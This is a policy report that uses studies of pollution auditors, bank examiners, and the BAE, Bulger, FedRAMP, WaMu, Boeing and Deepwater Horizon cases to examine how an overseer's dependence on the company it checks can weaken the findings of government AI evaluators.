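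The researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors had apparently been making up figures that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

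Under the old system, about 29% of readings across all the pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

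Average pollution from the plants also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings normally vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator was more likely to act on it. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it issued closure notices or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time, but it rarely did so for small violations.

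The 80% figure measures the effect of the whole package, not how much of the dishonesty was due to dependence. In terms of the publication rule, assigning auditors and paying them centrally removed the cost of reporting bad news, since a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor. The repeat visits and the bonus made honesty more valuable. Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate these effects experimentally, but reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. They also argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, because auditors could have taken the money and kept misreporting.

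Some false reporting continued under the new system: 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

The Gujarat experiment also suggests that a missing report can be informative. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could legally close them for it. Pollution fell less among the plants that filed than among all the plants in the experiment. The researchers took this as a sign that, under the old system, especially dirty plants tended not to file. If so, a regulator that read only the reports it received would have missed some of the worst polluters.

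### Two examiners for the same bank

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, which were private firms, American bank examiners are government employees, and some of them work for agencies with a strong interest in the local economy. Both the state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), oversee a bank with a state charter. A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork led them to take turns, with an examination every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble).

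Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two kinds of examiner on the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Banks normally have some choice of overseer, and a weak bank might pick a lenient one, which would bias a simple comparison. Under the rotation, a set schedule determined which examiner came next. Federal examiners were not especially likely to arrive just as a bank was getting into trouble, so any lasting difference in ratings had to come from the examiners.

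Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, making 62% of the downgrades when equally strict examiners would have made about half each. Their share was higher at banks supervised by the state and the Federal Reserve (73%) than at those supervised by the state and the FDIC (60%). State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades by giving more than half of the upgrades. The two differed most on the score for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

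These percentages make the disagreement look bigger than it was, because ratings seldom changed. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points at its first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed. State examiners tended to be more lenient, but they didn't routinely hide problems, and most examinations would have ended in the same rating whoever carried them out.

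The gap between state and federal bank ratings was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state examiners hesitated to crack down on banks when local jobs and lending were at risk. Ratings were closer to the federal standard in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more examiners with over five years' experience.

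The leniency may have done harm. The more a bank's federal ratings had exceeded its state ratings, the more likely it was to get into serious trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gap raised the likelihood by about 40%. This suggests that the federal examiners had often been right to worry. But the researchers concede that they can't say how strict an examiner ought to be, since a healthy economy will have some banks that take risks and fail.

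The study had a potential conflict of interest. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), addressed its comments on an early draft to two of the study's four economists at Federal Reserve Banks. The study compared the Federal Reserve with other overseers and found it the toughest. But it also found the FDIC stricter than the states, and the FDIC employed none of the four economists. The association had an interest in the outcome too, since it represents the officials whom the study called lenient.

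### Fees and former colleagues

State banking departments charge the banks they examine, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC receive no payment for examinations. A department funded by fees might be more lenient with the banks that pay the most. Economists have studied this possibility, including Kisin and Manela (2014) in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*.

Agarwal and colleagues had no data on fees, so they used bank size instead, because larger banks pay more. State examiners were about 30% more lenient towards a bank that was one standard deviation larger. Fees could explain this, but other explanations fit equally well. A big bank employs more local people, is harder to understand, and can more easily afford to change its charter and leave state supervision. A large AI developer might also get gentler treatment for several reasons, and outsiders would have trouble telling which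 one mattered.

The evidence on personal ties is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that states where many bank examiners later moved into finance were the least lenient, perhaps because banks hire good examiners and good examiners find more problems. If examiners had gone easy on banks in the hope of being hired, those states should have been the most lenient. The researchers also found no link between leniency and the usual measures of a state's corruption.

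*Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2023) found that nearly one in three American banks had a director who had once been a bank regulator or had advised one. Regulators disciplined these banks less effectively, and the banks shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net. The researchers argue that the connections biased regulators, and that this explains the results better than outright deals or directors teaching their banks how to evade the rules.

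The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. One tested whether examiners who might leave for industry are lenient in general, and the other tested whether a regulator is lenient towards a particular bank when a former colleague sits on its board. For an AI evaluator, a tester's vague hope of a job in the industry may matter less than a well-liked former colleague who now speaks for the developer. This is a guess from two studies of banks, but it would be fairly easy to check.

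Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied banks whose overseer, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), was abolished by the government. The OTS had also been responsible for Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008. The banks in the study came under stricter supervision after the change, but their lending to small businesses rose by about 10% on average. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that banks' lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners than under state ones.

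These results bear on the host agency's side of the publication rule, because officials who keep quiet to protect an industry assume that strictness would hurt it. Lending didn't suffer in these two cases, so such officials may sometimes overestimate the harm an adverse finding would do. A developer could still lose sales over a bad report even if its industry did well.

### Does closeness make overseers better informed?

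Some people defend close relations between overseers and companies by arguing that distant overseers miss things. State banking departments argue that their own examiners know the local economy and the people who run the banks. On this view, a lenient state rating could reflect better information. For example, a state examiner might know that a borrower whose loan looks risky to a federal examiner has always paid.

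However, the banks that state examiners rated more generously were more likely to get into serious trouble, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those examiners had better information. Better information also doesn't easily explain why the gap between the examiners widened in hard times, when the case for strictness was strongest.

Agarwal and colleagues rejected a more subtle defence, that the two kinds of examiner complement each other. In one version, banks might tell a friendly state examiner things they would never tell a strict federal one. But banks already had both kinds of examiner before the rotation began, often at the same time, so any such benefit was already available. When the two started taking turns, banks faced the strict examiner half as often, and their ratings became more generous compared with those of similar banks outside the system. In the other version,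 state examiners might handle routine checks and leave the harder cases to federal ones. That doesn't explain why state examiners kept upgrading banks that federal examiners had just downgraded.

The defenders are right that skill matters, since better-trained and more experienced examiners in the same study were less lenient. AI testers also need developers' help, so an evaluator that cut itself off from developers to protect its independence might never find the worst problems.

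Access therefore has value to the public, and an agency that stays silent to preserve it isn't necessarily acting badly. It may reason that withholding one finding this year will let it find and privately fix several flaws next year. But if future access outweighs publishing this year, it will probably do so again next year. The agency would then keep withholding findings to preserve access, and could never use what it learns against the developer's wishes.

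### From factories and banks to AI models

The studies of pollution auditors and bank examiners support the claim that dependence changes what overseers report, but they don't measure how much it changes an AI evaluator's reports. The 80% fall in false readings in Gujarat can't be used to estimate what reform would achieve for the British or American evaluator, because developers don't pay either one for its tests. Salaried scientists probably also find it harder to invent a result than auditors whose fees didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

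A closer parallel is the company's power over who oversees it. A plant in Gujarat could dismiss an auditor who reported too much, and a developer under a voluntary agreement can decline to send the evaluator its next model. The evaluator is in a weaker position in one respect, because an auditor who lost a client could look for another plant.

The influence of local interests on bank examiners probably applies best to AI evaluators. State examiners didn't need bribes to go easy on banks in a recession, because they worked for states that wanted to keep jobs and credit. The Commerce Department and DSIT have had a similar stake in their AI industries. If the parallel holds, evaluators in such departments would report most faithfully when the industry was healthy and more cautiously when a large developer was in difficulty or a foreign competitor was catching up.

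Bias in AI evaluation would probably take a different form. The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit to stay under, and their false readings clustered just below it. Few AI tests have an official pass mark, and much of an evaluator's report consists of judgements about how serious a weakness is or how much a safeguard has improved. An evaluator could therefore report every score correctly and still describe the results too favourably. The gap between bank examiners was widest when they rated a bank's management, which is also a matter of judgement.

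Bias would also be harder to catch in AI evaluations. Economists discovered it in Gujarat and in the banks because somebody else had measured the same plant or examined the same bank. Often only the developer and one evaluator have tested an unreleased model. Outsiders can test it after release, but by then the developer may have changed it. Two governments that tested the same model separately could compare their conclusions, much as economists compared the bank examiners. The comparison would reveal less if their evaluators exchanged results before writing them up, or if both depended on the same developer.

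None of these overseers worked for an agency that used the company's product. A state banking department can examine a bank without relying on it to deliver a public service or support a military operation. The available evidence on that kind of dependence comes from individual cases in which a government needed a partner it was supposed to police.

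## When has a government's need for a partner stopped enforcement?

In 2006 Britain ended a bribery investigation after Saudi Arabia threatened to withdraw its help against terrorism. FBI agents in Boston protected a gangster because he informed on other criminals. In 2024 American officials approved a Microsoft cloud product whose security they had been unable to check, largely because other agencies already used it. These cases show in unusual detail how a protected partner can escape scrutiny, but not how often it happens, since courts, legislators and journalists looked into them because something seemed to have gone badly wrong.

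### BAE Systems and Saudi Arabia

Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes major fraud and corruption. In July 2004 it began investigating whether the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with Al-Yamamah, a long series of contracts to supply Saudi Arabia with military aircraft. In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents and consultants. By July 2006 investigators were about to get access to Swiss bank accounts, according to the High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008).

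The SFO had not proved bribery. BAE maintained that the Saudi government had approved any payments, which would have made them lawful commissions. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, doubted that the evidence was strong enough, and the judges later warned that it would be unfair to assume BAE was guilty.

BAE hoped to sell Typhoon fighters to Saudi Arabia and warned the Attorney General that Britain would probably lose its largest export contract in a decade because of the investigation. The government also relied on Saudi intelligence about terrorists and on Saudi support for its diplomacy in the Middle East. The Cabinet Secretary made these arguments in December 2005, but the Attorney General and the SFO decided to continue the investigation. Matthew Cowie, who ran the case, had advised that any major inquiry into defence contracts was likely to have economic and political consequences.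 He thought investigators could not be independent if they took those consequences into account.

The prospect of the SFO seeing the Swiss accounts led to a direct threat. The Sunday Times reported that Prince Bandar bin Sultan of Saudi Arabia had told the Prime Minister's chief of staff to get the investigation stopped, or the Saudis would cancel the Typhoon purchase and end cooperation on intelligence and diplomacy. The government never formally admitted this, but it told the court to proceed as if it were true. Bandar had no opportunity to give his own account.

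Helen Garlick, the SFO's assistant director, was sceptical, pointing out that the government had made the same arguments a year earlier and that the consequences it feared had not followed. But the SFO had no intelligence of its own to check the warnings against. Its director, Robert Wardle, met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times and recalled the ambassador saying that "British lives on British streets were at risk". In December the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, wrote to the Attorney General urging him to reconsider. At a meeting three days later, Blair said it was the clearest case for intervention in the public interest that he had seen.

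Wardle ended the investigation on 14 December 2006 without being ordered to. The Criminal Justice Act 1987 gave him the power to make that decision, under the Attorney General's general supervision. He said that he had given no weight to commercial interests.

Wardle had a legal reason to say this. Article 5 of the OECD's anti-bribery convention forbids investigators from being influenced by the national economic interest or by possible effects on relations with another state, but it does not mention national security. Blair's letter likewise based its request on security, though it mentioned the Typhoon negotiations. The judges accepted that security was Wardle's real reason. Still, a government can easily satisfy a rule against protecting a partner for commercial reasons when the partner also matters for security.

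### Why the courts disagreed

The anti-corruption group Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged the decision, and in April 2008 two High Court judges ruled it unlawful. The judges accepted that a prosecutor could consider a risk to life, and they left it to the government to assess how large the risk was. But they objected to Wardle giving in to a threat. Parliament had given him the power to make an independent judgement, and in their view he had surrendered it to a third party. They held that an official may submit to a threat only if he can show a court that he had no alternative.

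The government's lawyer cited an episode from 1970, when the Attorney General released the hijacker Leila Khalid because Palestinian militants were threatening to kill hostages. The judges rejected the comparison. The militants could have carried out their threat at once, and governments had already negotiated with them at length. The Saudis had not threatened to kill anyone, and people would have died only if terrorists had planned an attack and Saudi intelligence had learned of it and deliberately kept it from Britain. The judges also found no evidence that anyone had tried to talk the Saudis out of the threat, or had told them that a British prosecutor could not lawfully give way to it.

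They argued that a strict test was necessary because powerful partners would make more threats if threats worked. They also worried that a government that privately wanted an investigation to end could use a threat as an excuse. Stopping this investigation had spared the British government commercial and diplomatic trouble.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling in July 2008. According to the legal blog Head of Legal, Lord Bingham, who gave the main opinion, thought the lower court had used the wrong test. The earlier cases on surrendering to threats had not involved competing public interests, but in this case fighting corruption conflicted with protecting public safety. The question was whether Wardle could lawfully weigh those interests as he had, not whether he could have done something else. He had consulted the ambassador and the Attorney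 General but had made the decision himself.

Bingham also found the Khalid case hard to distinguish from this one. The hostages in that case were in more immediate danger, but more people might have died if Saudi Arabia had stopped cooperating. He doubted whether a responsible official could have decided differently. Baroness Hale agreed that the decision was lawful but not that it was the only one open to Wardle, according to the claimants' summary published with Bingham, Hoffmann and colleagues' *Opinions of the Lords of Appeal* (2008).

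The Lords declined to decide whether Wardle had complied with Article 5 and left the article's meaning to an OECD working group. The claimants concluded that the article was unenforceable in Britain. In *TI (UK) regrets the end of the judicial review* (2008), Transparency International accused the government of being willing to ignore its commitments "for undisclosed and questionable reasons".

Hale also pointed out that it would have been easier for Wardle to agree with the Attorney General that the evidence was too weak. The investigation would still have ended, but campaigners would not have had an admission of surrender to challenge. An AI evaluator can always do something similar by calling an awkward result preliminary or asking for more testing, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the developer's importance influenced the decision.

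### What later happened to BAE

Wardle had told a parliamentary committee that the SFO's other investigations, including some into BAE, would discourage people from thinking they could get away with bribery. In February 2010 the SFO agreed to end all its investigations into the company. In return, BAE pleaded guilty to an accounting offence over the sale of a radar system to Tanzania and promised to pay up to £30 million, less any fine, for Tanzania's benefit. OCCRP's *BAE to Pay US$ 46 million for Tanzanian Education* (2012) reports that the company agreed to pay £29.5 million plus interest for education there.

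BAE had paid about $12.4 million to two companies owned by a marketing adviser, almost all of it through a secretive offshore company. The SFO did not allege that the money had paid for bribes. Mr Justice Bean thought it "naive in the extreme" to see the adviser as just a well-paid lobbyist, as the law firm CMS recounts in *BAE “accounting offence” settlement grudgingly allowed by Court*. But he couldn't sentence BAE for an offence that prosecutors had not charged, and he fined it £500,000. He also criticised the SFO for promising not to prosecute BAE for anything it had done before the settlement, disclosed or not. Transparency International's *BAE Systems settlement shows UK courts understand seriousness of bribery* (2010) complained that BAE had admitted no bribery and that no individual had been punished.

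The Tanzanian settlement is weak evidence that Britain was protecting a partner, because Britain did not depend on Tanzania for intelligence. CMS suggested that the SFO may have lacked the evidence to meet the demanding standard of the old bribery laws, which Parliament replaced in 2010.

The American case is more closely related to the investigation that Wardle stopped. According to BAE Systems (2010), the company announced in June 2007 that the US Justice Department had begun its own inquiry. Garlick had warned before the SFO's decision that the Americans might take up the case. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiring to make false statements about its anti-bribery controls and to break arms export laws. The court fined it $400 million.

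According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted providing substantial benefits to a Saudi official with influence over fighter purchases, without properly checking those benefits. It also admitted agreeing to transfer more than £10 million and a further $9 million to an intermediary's Swiss account, knowing that the intermediary would very probably pass some of the money to the same official.

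The United States valued Saudi cooperation too. But its prosecutors charged BAE with deceiving the American government, so they did not have to prove that anyone had taken a bribe. When one government drops a case, officials in another country can sometimes pursue it if they have their own grounds to act.

### The FBI's informants in Boston

James "Whitey" Bulger ran a criminal gang in Boston while he was an FBI informant. Agents had good reason to suspect him and his associate Stephen Flemmi, another informant, of serious crimes, including murder. But the FBI's priority was their rivals in the Italian-American Mafia, and few other sources could tell it as much about them.

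The agents who handled Bulger protected him themselves, without any legal authority. No senior official had weighed the public interest and decided to spare him, as Wardle had done with BAE. One of the agents, John Connolly, warned Bulger that an indictment was coming. Bulger fled in the mid-1990s and stayed free until 2011. Juries later convicted Connolly of racketeering and obstructing justice, and Bulger of racketeering that included murders.

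In its 2004 report *Everything Secret Degenerates*, the House Committee on Government Reform condemned the FBI's use of murderers as informants in New England, which it traced back to the 1960s. The Justice Department had rules meant to prevent such arrangements. In 2005 its Inspector General reviewed a sample of informant files from around the country and found that agents had broken the rules in most of them. A breach could be as minor as missing paperwork, so the finding doesn't show how often agents shielded criminals. But it suggests that written rules had limited influence on agents who wanted to keep their sources.

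Corruption also played a part in Boston, where Bulger gave agents gifts and money, so the FBI's need for intelligence is only part of the explanation. But the case shows that the people who deal with a partner every day can protect it without their superiors' approval. At an AI evaluator, the staff who arrange access to a developer's models would be in the most similar position. Their success depends on the relationship, and they could warn the developer about a planned test or argue for dropping it without anyone more senior knowing.

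### Microsoft's government cloud

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services that American agencies want to use. It is part of GSA, which also buys AI tools for the government. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation into FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft package that includes email and is meant for some of the government's most sensitive data. The reporters used internal memos, emails and minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some of their sources were anonymous.

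The review began in April 2020. FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved through the system and where it was encrypted. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail. Microsoft replied that the request was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not explain where data was encrypted and decrypted.

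In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, told Microsoft that he was ending the review and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted approval. By then his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams. The team got through only two of the package's many services. It found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and concluded that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security.

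The reviewers had found some faults in GCC High but could not see enough of the rest to judge whether the system as a whole was unsafe. AI evaluators with limited access to a model may well end up in the same position, and would have to decide whether to treat "we could not tell" as a finding against the model.

FedRAMP's rules also required outside auditors. Microsoft hired and paid them, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat had hired and paid theirs. A former reviewer said that two audit firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged auditors to pass on criticisms they were unwilling to put in their official reports. Kratos stands by its recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It said Microsoft had submitted all the required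 diagrams. Coalfire did not answer the reporters' questions.

The government needed GCC High because agencies had started using it before FedRAMP finished its review. The Justice Department did its own review and adopted the product in early 2020. It then spread to other agencies and to defence contractors such as Boeing. Removing it would have been expensive and technically difficult, and Justice officials thought it was better than the data centres it had replaced. Delay therefore helped Microsoft, whatever its cause, because each year without a decision added users whom a refusal would harm.

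The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. An official there told ProPublica that John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, had urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting in December 2023 the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. But the White House had encouraged Conrad to stand firm. Earlier in 2023 Chinese hackers had broken into a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, later investigated the breach. In the summer of 2024 the White House issued a memorandum calling for rigorous reviews.

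FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product, and that approval with conditions would be "better value". FedRAMP attached a report describing the deficiencies and warning of unknown risks. The reviewers were therefore able to report their adverse finding, at least to other agencies, but it did not lead to a refusal. The public learned of their doubts only from the press, more than a year later.

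No court has ruled on the decision, and conditional approvals were not unusual. GSA now describes FedRAMP's job more modestly than the White House did in 2024. It told ProPublica that the programme makes sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough, rather than deciding for them. On that view, the attached warning was sufficient. But many agencies lack the staff to review a complex product, and FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees after the Trump administration's cuts.

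The Justice Department is also responsible for pursuing contractors that mislead the government about security. If anyone had accused Microsoft of doing so, the department would have had to investigate one of its own suppliers over a product its officials had approved. No such case against Microsoft over GCC High is publicly known.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout the review and fixed problems where possible. Bergin admitted that Microsoft's diagrams had been imperfect, but blamed FedRAMP for asking for them without setting a standard. The company says it never received the second team's findings and has met the conditions of its approval. Rogers, who joined Microsoft in 2025, stands by her evaluation of the product, and the company denies that her hiring was connected to the approval. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but defended the programme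 and said it now has stronger oversight.

Bergin's complaint has some merit, because reviewers who have no agreed standard can keep asking for more, and a company can't tell when it has done enough. AI evaluators have the same problem, because nobody has settled what a developer must disclose for a test to count as adequate.

### How closely do these cases resemble AI evaluation?

FedRAMP is the closest match to AI evaluation because its reviewers had to judge a technical product, depended on the company for information, and worked for a government that already used the product. An AI model that an agency has built into its daily work could become just as hard to remove. Agencies would have less to lose if evaluators finished testing before anyone adopted the model, but later versions will reach agencies that already rely on earlier ones.

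Saudi Arabia and Bulger were also hard to replace. The British government called Saudi Arabia an irreplaceable source of intelligence. The comparison with AI developers holds for unreleased models but is weaker for office software, which GSA can get from several suppliers.

Secrecy made the government's arguments hard to test in the BAE case. Wardle had to rely on the ambassador and ministers' advisers to judge the danger, and some of the advisers worked for departments that wanted good relations with Saudi Arabia. The head of an AI evaluator could face the same difficulty if intelligence officials warned that a critical report would end their access to a model. The NSA's secret benchmark for hacking ability would make such a warning harder to question for anyone without access to classified information.

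The threat in that case also came from a foreign government, not from BAE, although the company had warned long before of the damage to relations. An AI evaluator could likewise have to deal with both a company and a foreign government, as AISI did when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it. A British official deciding whether to publish a harsh report about an American model might reasonably worry about how both Washington and the developer would react.

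But the SFO and the FBI could bring criminal cases, and FedRAMP could refuse its approval. The British and American AI evaluators have no such powers, so a developer has less to fear from them and less reason to put pressure on their governments. The EU's AI Office is more like the SFO, the FBI and FedRAMP because it can act on what it finds.

On the other hand, a government can drop an evaluation more quietly than a prosecution. Wardle had to make a formal decision and defend it, and the campaigners' lawsuit made Blair's letter and the SFO's internal advice public. An evaluator can abandon a line of testing without a formal decision to challenge. That is closer to the case of the FBI's Boston office, where the protection lasted for years because so few people knew about it.

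### Can a state rightly put security first?

The best defence of the BAE decision is that a government's first duty is to protect people's lives. Garlick, who had been sceptical of the warnings, came to find this persuasive. She asked how the SFO could claim that an uncertain prosecution had been more important if the investigation led to another attack like the London bombings of July 2005. The Lords accepted the same basic point, and it would be strange to insist that officials must pursue every case regardless of the consequences.

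Yet this defence depends on the danger being real and on officials having looked for another way to avoid it. The High Court wanted judges to check whether officials had looked, while the Lords left more to the official's judgement. The Lords' approach lets a prosecutor act to save lives in an emergency, but it does little to discourage the next threat. The ministers who warn the prosecutor about the danger may also benefit from the partner's goodwill.

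The argument is weaker when officials use it to justify softening an evaluation. Prosecuting a partner can damage the relationship, so a government may have to choose between the two. But an evaluator can give ministers a full, secret report without embarrassing the developer in public, and ministers can then decide to use the model despite the risk. If the evaluator softens the report to protect the partnership, ministers no longer know what risk they are accepting. Security may justify keeping the details of a dangerous capability from the public, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a model is safer than the tests found, or hiding a failed safeguard from the agencies about to rely on it.

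## When has reliance on an industry's money or expertise weakened its overseer?

Officials protected Saudi Arabia, Whitey Bulger and Microsoft because they wanted something from them besides compliance with the law. An overseer can also need an industry's help to do its own job. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the American savings banks it supervised. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's employees to do much of its checking of Boeing's aircraft. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) policed safety on offshore oil rigs, but also leased out the seabed and collected the government's oil revenue.

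All three had legal powers that the British and American AI evaluators lack, yet each failed to prevent a disaster at a company it oversaw.

### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Washington Mutual, which held more than $188 billion in insured deposits, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. It was a thrift, a type of bank required to hold most of its assets in mortgage lending. Congress had created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after an earlier crisis among thrifts, to charter and regulate them. The FDIC, which insured the deposits, was the bank's second overseer.

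From 2004 to 2008, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 staff report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. They criticised its lending, risk management and property appraisals. The bank promised to correct the problems but didn't. OTS took no public enforcement action until late 2008, when the bank was already losing billions of dollars.

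A count of deficiencies is a crude measure, since examiners can probably find a great deal wrong at any bank of that size. But the examiners repeatedly raised significant problems, reporting them to both the bank and their own superiors. OTS had the power to order the bank to fix these problems but failed to act on the findings.

OTS managers seem to have believed they could point out a problem and then rely on the bank's assurance that it was fixed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described examiners as frustrated and demoralised, and supervisors as hesitant to take formal action even after years of serious deficiencies. It concluded that OTS treated the banks as "constituents". At a hearing in 2010, the Treasury's Inspector General agreed with Senator Tom Coburn's suggestion that OTS had been almost an "enabler" of the bank's conduct.

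OTS also resisted and at times impeded the FDIC's examinations. A stricter second examiner, like the federal ones Agarwal and colleagues studied, can't correct a lenient first examiner who controls access to the bank.

The fees may explain some of this leniency. Washington Mutual was the largest thrift that OTS supervised, and a thrift could change its charter and pay a different regulator instead. This risk of losing fees is the concern behind the studies of fee-funded supervisors. The fees gave OTS a motive, but they don't prove that it acted on it. The Senate investigators also criticised the FDIC, which did not charge for its examinations. OTS received the harshest criticism because it was the bank's primary regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*. OTS managers might also have deferred to a large and profitable bank without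 thinking about their budget.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the remaining bank regulators. Granja and Leuz found that these regulators were stricter than the office had been.

The closest parallel with AI evaluation is OTS's habit of privately telling banks what was wrong and trusting them to fix it. AISI also reports weaknesses to developers, and OpenAI fixed those it reported in GPT-5. But an evaluator that kept finding the same weakness in one model after another and told only the developer would be repeating OTS's mistake.

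### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA has to certify that a new airliner meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part and calculation, so American law lets it delegate some of the work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing pays its representatives, who work alongside the aircraft's designers but act for the FAA when they check a design. The agency decides which items to check itself and supervises the checks it delegates.

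The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed less than five months later, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that both planes crashed within 13 minutes of take-off. Before each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Congressional investigators quoted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* said Boeing had concealed the software's existence from pilots.

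The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". One of the five main factors in the committee's report was the conflict of interest of Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

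The FAA's main failure was not finding the danger. Boeing withheld crucial information from the agency in several critical instances. The FAA had left so much of the checking to Boeing's employees that the people most likely to notice what was missing worked for Boeing.

FAA specialists also told the investigators that their managers had overruled them in Boeing's favour. One dispute was over whether fragments from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. The cables had nothing to do with the two crashes, but the dispute shows that the FAA could fail to act on a possible hazard its own engineers had identified.

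Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", Airline Weekly reported. But the Transportation Department's Inspector General also concluded that weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation processes had hindered its oversight of the aircraft.

When the report came out, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said he would soon propose legislation to change how the FAA certifies aircraft (Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020)). Congress passed a reform that December. Manufacturers' employees can still check designs for the FAA, but the agency must now approve each new person whom a maker of large airliners picks. The law also bars the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with these employees. Congress evidently thought the FAA could not do without Boeing's engineers, so it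 tried to protect the ones who act for the government.

AISI and CAISI do their own testing, which puts them in a better position than the FAA was in with the Boeing 737 MAX. They still have to ask the developer how it trained a model, what went wrong during development, and whether the version they are testing is the one customers will get. If the developer leaves something out, the evaluator may have no other source.

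### Oil revenue and safety in one agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) handled most of the federal government's work on offshore oil. It leased seabed to companies, collected the money they owed, reviewed their drilling plans, issued permits, inspected rigs and enforced the safety rules. A 1978 law directed the government to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while protecting people and the environment.

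On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling BP's Macondo well off Louisiana, killed 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that had made the well more dangerous, at least seven of which saved time. The federal offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had approved one of the nine, BP's decision to set a cement plug in seawater 3,000 feet below the seabed.

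The commission found that MMS had favoured development over safety for years. Politicians wanted revenue from leases, while companies wanted more areas to drill and quicker permits. When the agency resisted, the industry often got Congress or other politicians to intervene, for example by shortening the time allowed to review drilling plans. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said that the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

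Under several administrations, MMS tried to require oil companies to run a documented safety management system covering both their staff and their contractors. This mattered because the companies increasingly hired contractors for work critical to a well's safety, while MMS directly regulated only the company in charge. The industry opposed the rule, and MMS adopted it only in September 2010, five months after the explosion.

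MMS also proposed to collect more data on offshore accidents. Companies complained about the cost, the White House budget office agreed with them, and MMS dropped the proposal. As a result, the law did not require companies to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Such reports could have warned the agency that a serious accident was becoming more likely.

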